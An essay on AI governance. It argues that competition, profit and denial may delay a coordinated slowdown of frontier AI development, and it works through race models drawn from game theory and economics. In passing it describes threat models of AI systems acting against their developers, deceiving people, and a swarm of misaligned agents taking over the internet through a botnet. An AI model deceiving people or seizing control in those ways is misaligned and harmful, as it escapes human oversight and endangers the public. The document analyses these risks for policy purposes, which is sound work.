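# Why a coordinated response to advanced AI risk may come too late: competition, profit and denial

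## The argument and what counts as delay

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think that later models could do enormous harm: by helping someone make a biological weapon, by attacking computer networks, or by acting against their developers' intentions in ways nobody can stop. Many of the same people also expect companies and governments to respond too late, even after clear warnings. That is a separate claim, about institutions rather than technology, and its premises run roughly like this:

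1. Some AI systems may become dangerous enough that someone ought to slow, restrict or withdraw them.
2. Such a step works only if several companies or states take it together.
3. Competition, profit and denial each keep companies and states from taking it in time.
4. So the response comes late, or never comes.

The more parties a response needs, the more likely it is to be late. If five developers must all join, and each has an 80 percent chance of joining in time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. This assumes that they decide independently, but in practice a developer's decision depends partly on how many rivals have already signed. Still, one obstacle in one indispensable company can be enough to delay the response, so the argument can hold even if competition, profit and denial are not all strong everywhere.

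### What an intervention would be

A developer can delay training a model, hold back the release of a finished one, or withdraw one that customers already use. Several developers can also keep building but accept a joint limit on their speed.

These steps need different numbers of participants. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order involved one department and one company, so intervention does not always require several parties. The claim that it does becomes plausible when a rival can soon offer an equally dangerous model, because an order to one company then leaves the danger in place.

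Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail independent testing, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A day later, Amadori objected in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI, that the world needs limits on development, and that limits on deployment do not address catastrophic risk. The objection has some force, since an unreleased model can still do damage from inside the company that trained it. It also makes the problem harder, because a limit on development has to bind everyone who could build the model, wherever they are.

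The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, define the speed limit as a cap on how far a technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the risk itself. Outside assessors would hold each frontier company to, for example, a 1 percent existential risk per month. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month (the chance of disaster in a month, given that it has not happened yet) comes to about 11 percent over a year.

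### Telling competition, profit and denial apart

Competition, profit and denial look the same from outside, because in each case the company keeps building. We can tell them apart by asking whether a developer would sign a binding agreement to slow down if every rival that matters also signed, inspectors could verify that all of them kept to it, and a breach carried a serious penalty.

If only competition was holding a developer back, it would accept an agreement that made its rivals slow down too, because it already wanted to slow down and feared only that others would not. If profit was holding it back, it would refuse even though it accepts the risk, because slowing down costs it revenue whether or not its rivals also slow down, while much of the harm would fall on other people. If the developer is in denial, it would refuse because it does not accept that there is a risk worth slowing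 down for.

The diagnosis matters because each cause calls for a different remedy, and people on the same side have disagreed about the cause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, asked AI companies to pause. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote that they believed the companies would themselves like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to go on. Six months later its co-founder Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because they were in a "race to the bottom". Both statements imply that the companies would sign a joint agreement to pause. A year after the request, Aguirre (2024) wrote *The Pause Letter* for the same institute. He accused the companies of placing profit above people and concluded that someone would have to impose safety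 from outside. On his account only law will be enough, because companies can decline a voluntary agreement.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the purely competitive case, in which an organisation recognises a risk but deploys anyway because it expects its competitors to proceed. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) is an example of refusal on the ground that the risk is unreal. It points out that three years after the first calls for a pause "humans are still around". Such disbelief is different from denial, which means failing to accept evidence because accepting it would be costly or painful. Refusing the offer does not show which is at work, because someone in denial and someone who honestly judges the evidence to be weak would both refuse and give the same reason.

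Signatures can also mislead. A leading company may sign an agreement because it would preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes roughly this complaint about Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A party that is behind may refuse because the agreement would keep it behind, even if it fully accepts the risk and cares little about revenue. China's description of the American proposals as a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*) could be a refusal of this kind. The test therefore works cleanly only for an agreement that leaves nobody's position worse, and such an agreement would be hard to write. The test also depends on whether the offer is real, because a chief executive can say "we would stop if everyone did" without giving anything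 up.

### When waiting is reasonable

A government that has not yet acted is not necessarily late. Early rules impose burdens and may be the wrong ones. If better evidence is coming, keeping the decision open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

A simple case shows how much. Let acting now cost *c*. A government that waits will learn whether the danger is real, and the probability that it is real is *p*. If it is, the government acts then, pays *c*, and also suffers an extra loss *d*, from harm in the meantime and from a harder job. On average, waiting is cheaper when

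*p*(*c* + *d*) < *c*, which is the same as *d* < *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

With a 20 percent chance of real danger, waiting is better only if the extra loss is less than four times the cost of acting. With a 50 percent chance, the extra loss must be smaller than the cost of acting. If the extra loss is a thousand times the cost, waiting is better only when the chance of danger is below about one in a thousand.

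All of this assumes that the government can still act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, draws on earlier work for the point that waiting preserves an option only if a meaningful decision remains afterward.

Koh and Sanguanmoo apply the same idea to developers. In their model, a technology is either good or harmful, nobody knows which, and its scale can rise or stay where it is but never fall. People learn about it both by scaling it up, which risks locking in something harmful, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits but keeps open the option of stopping. So "let's wait for more evidence" can mean that regulators hold off while developers press ahead, or the opposite, that developers hold off while everyone else studies what they have built. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, an adaptive speed limit gives society the best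 worst-case result, whatever the developer privately learns.

The problem with leaving control until later is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who set it out in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then companies have built on the technology, and customers and workers depend on it. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring choices that people can correct afterwards, rather than giving up on control.

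The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, supports this with examples from air pollution, aviation and nuclear power. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from coal-fired electricity fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Regulators acted after the pollution had begun, but they were able to catch up because they understood how the pollutants did their damage and because, as the article concedes, the environment did not suddenly collapse in the meantime. The article's list of hard cases includes new causal mechanisms of harm and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI well.

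Governments face this dilemma too, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it the "evidence dilemma." Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave no time to prepare. The report offers a partial solution, which is to write rules in advance that take effect when particular evidence appears. Such rules let governments prepare while they wait for that evidence.

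### How early is early enough

A response is late, then, if it starts after the last date that would let it finish before the harm becomes unacceptable. Waiting until that date can be sensible, but waiting longer counts as delay even when the reasons for it sound good.

Suppose that the damage an AI system could do doubles every 4 months, and that a response takes 12 months from the decision to the point where it works. Possible damage doubles three times in those 12 months, an eightfold increase, so the response must start by the time possible damage reaches one eighth of the unacceptable level. In general, if a response takes *R* months and possible damage doubles every *D* months, the response must start by the time possible damage reaches 2^(−*R*/*D*) times the unacceptable level.

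| Time the response takes | Damage doubles every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 6% | 25% |

A government that starts responding when possible damage reaches half the unacceptable level would be too late, though most people would call it prompt. If possible damage doubles every 4 months and the response takes 12 months to work, possible damage will reach the unacceptable level after 4 months and four times that level by the time the response works.

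The 4 months are an assumption, because nobody has measured a doubling time for the damage AI could do. The closest solid figure Gan cites is for the computing power that developers use to train models, which has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Damage may grow faster or slower than this input, or in jumps. The example also treats the response as useless until it is complete, but a partial measure may slow the growth from the first month. Even so, shortening the response does as much good as noticing the danger sooner. Testing laboratories, reporting duties and legal powers that already exist all shorten it.

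### The 2023 pause letter and the dispute over its timing

On March 22, 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if that could not happen quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, auditing, and liability for harm. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter. No company paused, and Tegmark told The Guardian that he had not expected them to.

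Three and a half years later, amid many calls to slow down, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" but that slowing down makes sense now. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act coherently and deceive people effectively, so they are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger.

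This is a claim about productivity, which Gan's model quantifies. In his scenario, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research needs at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of delay before a rival catches up. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the same protection would take 69 months and the plan would fail. These inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But they show that Amodei's position requires productivity to have been very low in 2023 and to be much higher now. Gan also shows that later isn't always better, because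 although late research may teach more and has less time to go out of date, it does nothing about dangers that came before it. And if someone has already broken a limit, a late pause cannot undo that.

There is some evidence that Amodei did not invent his condition afterwards to excuse having waited. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) reported him saying that the models of the day were "not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk, but that agents, systems that act on a person's behalf, would change that. He had named the condition two years before he judged that developers had met it.

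The better reply to him is that the Institute wanted the six months for more than laboratory research. Setting up a regulator, counting computer chips and deciding who pays for harm don't require a deceptive model to study. The Institute's staff said in 2023 that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", which was a reason to start it then.

In his June essay, Amodei answers with the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so legislation would probably have missed the important ones. He cites Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy as a warning, writing that when requirements are fixed in a list, those that turn out to matter very little can easily absorb 95 percent of the compliance effort. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. This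 is a good argument against detailed technical rules in 2023, but a much weaker one against general capacity, such as inspectors with access and a legal power to order a halt, which would speed up the response to almost any danger.

Others attack the letter from the opposite side. The forum post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, for example, argues that work would move to places outside the pause. A commenter replied that this objection assumes, without argument, that international control would fail. The Institute answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That is consistent with the AI Futures Project's later estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had halted.

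The Internet Governance Project adds that the disasters did not come, and that American unemployment was 4.3 percent in June 2026. This does count against the letter's urgency, because the models that a six-month pause would have delayed did not cause a catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about what comes next. If damage doubles every few months, the years before the last few doublings look quiet, just as they would if there were no danger at all. Aguirre had already objected to waiting until the danger is obvious, arguing that the time to brake is before the front wheels are over the cliff.

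In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. If that is the unacceptable level, it arrives between March and September 2027, and a response that takes 12 months had to start between March and September 2026. One that takes two years, which is quick for Congress, had to start in 2025. So even if Amodei is right that 2023 was too early, on his figures September 2026 was either the last moment to start or already too late. Anthropic immediately committed to the part of his plan that it could carry out alone, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The plan's limits on speed require other companies to take part and, for some forms of coordination, government support.

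## Why a group may fail to do what all its members want

A developer that would like everyone to slow down may still race because its rivals are racing. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which each member of a group acts on its own interest and together they produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with an example from ice hockey. After a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in 1969, one player told Newsweek that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but that he did so "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he promised to wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling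 reports that he still played without one.

### Free riding and the size of the group

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested people "will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless their group is quite small or something compels or rewards its members. People who can't be excluded from a benefit have little reason to help provide it, because they can free ride on what others contribute.

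Suppose a safety measure costs the developer that takes it 6 and produces 30 of benefit, which all developers share equally. With two developers, each gets 15, so either would pay the full 6 itself. With ten, each gets 3, and none will pay 6 to get 3, although the group would gain a net 24.

Unequal shares can rescue the larger group. If one of the ten gets 12 of the 30, it will pay for the measure and the other nine will ride free. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the idea to great powers, which might set and enforce AI safety standards for their own sake and protect everyone else as a by-product. They also warn that great powers acting separately may make the race worse. (The same arithmetic helps a few companies with large stakes to out-lobby a public whose members each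 have a small one.)

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so group size alone does not make failure likely. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom points out in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Olson was less gloomy than the people who quote him. Olson left open whether groups of intermediate size would act, and he defined such groups by how noticeable each member's behaviour is, not by how many members they have. On that definition, five AI companies are a small group when they release products, which everyone sees, but a larger one when they train models in private.

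### Whose effort counts

In the example, one developer's payment was enough to protect everybody. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) showed that this condition matters a great deal, because a group's protection may equal the sum of its members' efforts, the smallest effort or the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with the defence of a city. A wall's strength may depend on the combined work of all its builders or on its lowest point. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

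Suppose five developers would choose care levels of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 if each had only itself to rely on. Under Varian's assumptions, when safety depends on total effort, the developer that wants 9 supplies all of it and the other four contribute nothing. When safety depends on the weakest link, care settles at 2 or lower, because no developer gains by being more careful than the least careful one. Adding a sixth developer that would choose 1 leaves the total at 9 but lowers the weakest link to 1.

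Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes a statement by scientists who want governments to treat AI safety as a single good that protects everyone. That label is too broad to settle which kind of public good AI safety is, or who must take part.

Research on controlling AI is mostly a best-shot good, because once one laboratory finds a reliable method and publishes it, nobody else needs to find it. Hirshleifer found that such goods are underprovided more severely than goods that depend on everyone's total effort. Each laboratory can hope that another will do the work. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety advances also make AI more capable, which gives a laboratory or a government a reason not to share them. A published method also protects people only from the developers that use it, so adoption may still be a weakest-link problem.

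A slowdown is different because developers contribute by holding back. For this reason, the research group AI Impacts (2016) puts nuclear non-proliferation in a separate class and calls it "mutual restraint". How many developers must join depends on the danger. If accidents and misuse grow with the number of powerful systems in use, total effort matters, and a coalition of most developers achieves most of the benefit. If a single uncontrolled system could do catastrophic harm everywhere, success depends on the weakest link, so every developer able to build such a system must take part, and their number grows as others catch up. The worst dangers behind the calls for a slowdown are largely of this second kind, which is why one company's refusal matters so much.

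Hirshleifer found that underprovision is milder when a group's protection depends on its weakest link, and experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* support him. A member who cuts its own effort also cuts its own protection, so free riding isn't worthwhile. This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer that races while others hold back may win the market.

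### Two developers and one number

In a small game that includes that prize, two developers, A and B, each choose to slow down or race. Before counting the risk of disaster, each gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer that races also adds an expected disaster loss of *x* to both, so each loses *x* if one races and 2*x* if both do.

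If B slows, racing raises A's payoff from 3 to 4 but adds *x* to A's loss, so A prefers to race when *x* is below 1. If B races, A suffers a loss of *x* from B's racing whatever A does. Racing too gains A 2 but adds another *x* to its loss, so A prefers to race when *x* is below 2. The same holds for B.

In these tables A's payoff comes first. With *x* = 0.5:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
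| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 3.5 |
| **A races** | 3.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 3.5 rather than 3 if B slows down, and 1 rather than −0.5 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Promises don't help without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking its promise. A penalty above 0.5 for racing would keep A to an agreement as long as B kept to it, and a penalty above 1.5 would make A slow down even if B raced.

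With *x* = 1.5:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

Now A wants to slow if B slows and to race if B races, which makes this an assurance game. It has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither developer gains by changing only its own choice: both slow, or both race. Once both have slowed, neither has a reason to cheat, so they need trust more than penalties. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, A does better by slowing when *q* is above 2 − *x*. This threshold is 50 percent here, but it would be 80 percent if *x* were 1.2.

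With *x* = 2.5:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −2.5, 1.5 |
| **A races** | 1.5, −2.5 | −3, −3 |

Slowing is now better whatever the rival does. Each developer would slow down without any agreement, provided that it saw the danger accurately.

Only *x* differs between these tables, and developers have to estimate it. Suppose *x* is really 2.5 but both developers put it at 0.5. They race, expecting 1 each, and get −3. Better evidence about the danger would have stopped them without a treaty. Disagreement can be just as harmful. If A believes *x* is 1.5 and B believes it is 0.5, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race as well.

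Accurate beliefs may not be enough, because *x* covers only the developer's own loss. If a disaster would mean a loss of 0.5 for each developer and 1,000 for the rest of the world, two perfectly informed developers are still in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. The rest of the world's loss is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who decide. The rival's loss is also an externality, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that a developer that counts its own ruin in full will still deploy too early, because it leaves out the other's ruin.

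The result for *x* above 2 also depends on a total-effort assumption, that each racer adds danger of its own. Suppose instead that one racing developer is enough to cause the whole loss *x*, and a second adds nothing. If B races, A suffers *x* either way and gains 2 by racing, so A races however large *x* is. In this version every *x* above 1 gives an assurance game, and no *x* is large enough to make slowing A's best choice whatever B does. Fear still helps, because a larger *x* reduces how much A must trust B to slow. The trust needed is now 2/(1 + *x*), which is 80 percent when *x* is 1.5 and 10 percent when *x* is 19.

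### Is AI development a prisoner's dilemma?

People often write about the AI race as if it were simply a prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, argues that companies that keep going would benefit from the restraint of those that pause, and concludes that only enforceable regulation will work. Supporters of racing use the same game to argue that their own side should try to win, since racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes their view.

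Nobody can be excluded from the protection that other developers' restraint provides, so developers can free ride on it. Juvshik also calls AI itself a public good, like a subway, which confuses the technology with that protection. Companies can and do refuse access to their models, as Anthropic had to when the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users.

The prisoner's dilemma holds only for some values of *x*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a much richer model. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high.

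The race may also not be a prisoner's dilemma, which requires both players to prefer slowing together to racing together. Someone who expects great benefits from fast progress may not have that preference. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets a payoff of 2 in a round when both develop unsafely and only 1 when both develop safely, which game theorists call Deadlock. Caution can become worthwhile only over a whole race, as the risk builds up. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Joint caution is therefore better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent. Anyone who thinks it is far lower will see an enforced slowdown as a loss for everybody, and arguments about trust or inspections will not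 change their mind.

After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh report. If they mean it, the companies aren't playing Deadlock. But they could be playing either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both a developer would like everyone to slow down. We could tell which only after a rival had verifiably slowed and the developer had a chance to race past it. No frontier developer has yet faced that choice. Until one does, inspections and penalties look like the safer design, since they work in a prisoner's dilemma and also supply the trust that an assurance game needs.

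### More players, more rounds and unequal positions

Adding developers can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. In the assurance game above, *x* is 1.5, so two racers together cause each developer a loss of 3. If five racers together cause the same loss of 3, each adds only 0.6. If racing still gains a developer between 1 and 2, that gain now exceeds the loss the developer adds, so racing is again the better choice whatever the others do.

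When the outcome depends on the least cooperative player, extra players instead make it harder to trust that everyone will slow. If a developer has four rivals and each slows with an independent probability of 80 percent, all four will slow only 41 percent of the time. If a single racer is enough to do the full competitive and physical damage, slowing is worthwhile only when *x* is above about 3.9, compared with 1.5 for one such rival.

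But a group doesn't always need everyone. Schelling uses *k* for the smallest number of members who gain by restraining themselves even though the rest do not. If whaling ships want a lighthouse, *k* depends only on how many must share the cost before it is worth paying, and free riders do no harm. If the ships want to save the whales, no amount of restraint by some will help if enough others keep hunting freely. Shared testing of AI models is like building the lighthouse, but a slowdown is like saving the whales if outsiders can quickly do the work that members give up.

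Schelling also distinguishes improvements that last on their own once people reach them from those that need coercion or a binding contract. The first kind can be hard to reach because everyone waits for the others to switch. A large enough coalition can bring in the rest by switching first, since its switch makes switching the best choice for them too. Heal and Kunreuther call this "tipping" a group from the worse equilibrium to the better one. For AI, this would mean first recruiting the developers whose restraint would most change their rivals' incentives, rather than waiting for all developers to sign at once.

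Repetition can also help. Suppose A and B play the game with *x* = 0.5 every month, and each slows until the other races, then always races after that. A developer that cheats gains 0.5 in the first month and loses 2 in every later one. A developer does better by keeping the agreement as long as the chance of the game continuing from each month to the next is above 20 percent. If cheating stays hidden for four months, that chance must be above 67 percent. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals see each other's internal progress only after a delay. Repetition gives no protection if a few months of racing can win a permanent lead or cause the disaster, because then there is no later round in which to punish cheating.

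So far the two developers have been identical. Suppose instead that B is behind and gets an extra 1 from racing because it might overtake A. At *x* = 1.5, B now races whatever A does, so A races too, even though both accept the same estimate of the danger. When the danger is greater, the leader may slow down anyway while the laggard races past it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome "Subversion".

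In this example, a small payment from A to B could solve the problem. B would gain only 0.5 by racing while A slows, so a payment of 1 on condition that B slows would remove the temptation. A would still come out well ahead, because moving from a joint race to a joint slowdown is worth 4 to A. The payment might be access to technology or a share of the profits. A would need to know whether B had really slowed.

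### Groups that change their own rules

All these games treat the payoffs and rules as fixed. In *Reflections on the commons*, the first chapter of her book, Ostrom warns that this assumption makes such models dangerous as metaphors for policy. Fishers, farmers and companies can often change their situation, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who are in jail.

She begins with two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other gets −1. If both overgraze, they earn nothing. The usual remedy is a government that fines overgrazers. If the government makes no mistakes, a fine of 2 makes restraint the better choice. But if it punishes 30 percent of the innocent and misses 30 percent of the guilty, a herder whose neighbour shows restraint earns 9.4 by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both therefore overgraze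 and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than having no government. The fine works only if the government judges correctly more than 75 percent of the time.

The larger the fine, the less accurate inspectors need to be. With a fine of 10, the required accuracy falls to 55 percent. For AI, this means heavy penalties can partly make up for imperfect inspection, though no fine will work if inspectors are no more accurate than chance.

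Ostrom's alternative is for the herders to write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. She points out that professional sports leagues do this, employing officials to catch players who break the rules. Her best-known case is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best fishing spots in the early 1970s. After more than a decade of trial and error, they had a system that worked. Each September they drew lots for named fishing sites, and every day each boat moved one site along, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Enforcement took little effort, because anyone who sneaked into a good site met the fisher whose turn it was. The fishers settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

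Cases like this show that a group can avoid ruining itself without an outside ruler. They don't show that groups usually succeed, and Ostrom also describes fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka that failed. The lasting arrangements she studied had features such as clear boundaries, monitoring, penalties that started small, and rules that the users themselves could change.

Frontier developers have some of these advantages. They are few, they know each other, and they depend on large computing facilities that are hard to hide completely. But they would not come across a rival's secret training run in the course of their work, as Alanya fishers came across cheats, so monitoring would require inspectors or technical means that the fishers did not need. Companies may also need a government's permission to make such a pact, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output.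 The fishers could make mistakes for ten years because they still had a fishery after a bad season and could try again. Developers can also learn from small failures, such as a leaked model or a breach of a testing agreement, but not from an irreversible disaster.

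## Models of a race between AI developers

In the games above, each developer chooses only whether to slow down or race, and the payoffs are assumed. Economists and AI researchers have built fuller models, in which developers choose how careful to be, when to stop or how fast to go, and the payoffs follow from assumptions about profit and danger. Their results conflict on whether greater danger makes developers more careful and whether it helps if developers know more about each other's progress, both of which matter to regulators.

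### Trading safety for speed

Later papers usually start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity and *e* = 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

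Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance at

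*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity would make two teams completely safe and bring five teams down to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at *e* = 1:

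| | Teams know nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 2, two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 2, five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 10, two teams** | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| **μ = 10, five teams** | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Knowing every team's capability usually increases the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. But if enmity and μ are both low, teams with this knowledge can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. However, when μ is 10, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, and teams that know only their own capability are slightly safer in a field of five than in a field of two, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is seldom weak.

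The big limitation is that each team chooses only once. It can't use what it knows about a rival to check a promise or respond to a betrayal, so that knowledge can't help. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, keep the single choice but make firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They too find that more firms means more speed and less safety. Above a critical market size, they find, firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, even though the firms expect to lose by reaching it.

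### A disaster that hits everyone equally

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan shows how a firm can race towards an expected loss. Suppose there are two developers, and deploying an AGI costs 1. There is an 80 percent chance that the AGI works, in which case it is worth *V* to the developer that deployed it and nothing to the rival. There is a 20 percent chance that it goes wrong, in which case each developer loses 100.

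A developer that deploys first expects a payoff of 0.8*V* − 20 − 1, and one that lets its rival go first expects −20. Both payoffs include the loss of 20, so going first is better whenever *V* is above 1.25. But deploying makes an expected profit only when *V* is above 26.25. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". At *V* = 10, for example, going first is worth −13 and going second −20, so the developer deploys. If the disaster costs 1,000 instead of 100, the region widens because its upper limit rises to 251.25, but the developer still deploys at any *V* above 1.25.

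This leaves out the possibility that neither developer deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. Tan omits it deliberately because he assumes the race is already under way and the rival will deploy if given the chance. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual caution can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

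A little doubt about whether its rival will deploy is enough for the risk of disaster to deter a developer again. Suppose a developer at *V* = 10 expects a payoff of −13 from deploying today, and that if it waits, its rival will also hold back with probability *q*. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −20(1 − *q*), which is better than −13 when *q* is above 35 percent. With the larger disaster, waiting is better when *q* is above 3.5 percent. The size of the disaster is therefore irrelevant only to a developer that is certain its rival will go ahead, and it matters a great deal to any other. This makes the belief that "they will build it anyway" dangerous in itself, because it removes the deterrent.

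The cancellation also depends on both developers being equally safe. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's only 70 percent, it loses 30 by going second and 21 by deploying even a worthless system, so it would deploy. A worse disaster would then make it hurry more. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and finds the underlying belief, that one's own system is safer, in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. By the same arithmetic, a developer that thought its rival was safer would become more willing to wait as the potential disaster grew worse.

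The risk also cancels out only if both developers would suffer equally. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which unsafe development pays more in every round, but the eventual setback can strike only the winner or joint winners. The risk doesn't cancel out in that game, so a larger risk is a reason for care. Real accidents can be of either kind. A break-in by a company's own agents mostly hurts that company and its victims, while losing control of a very capable system could hurt everybody.

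One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example, the first developer would wait as long as is best for the two developers together only if the second received about 49 percent of the value. Giving the second 25 percent only raises the lower limit from 1.25 to 2.5. This is discouraging for modest profit-sharing schemes, but the result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which may be wrong in a market where customers can switch to a later product.

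### Stopping when a rival may not notice

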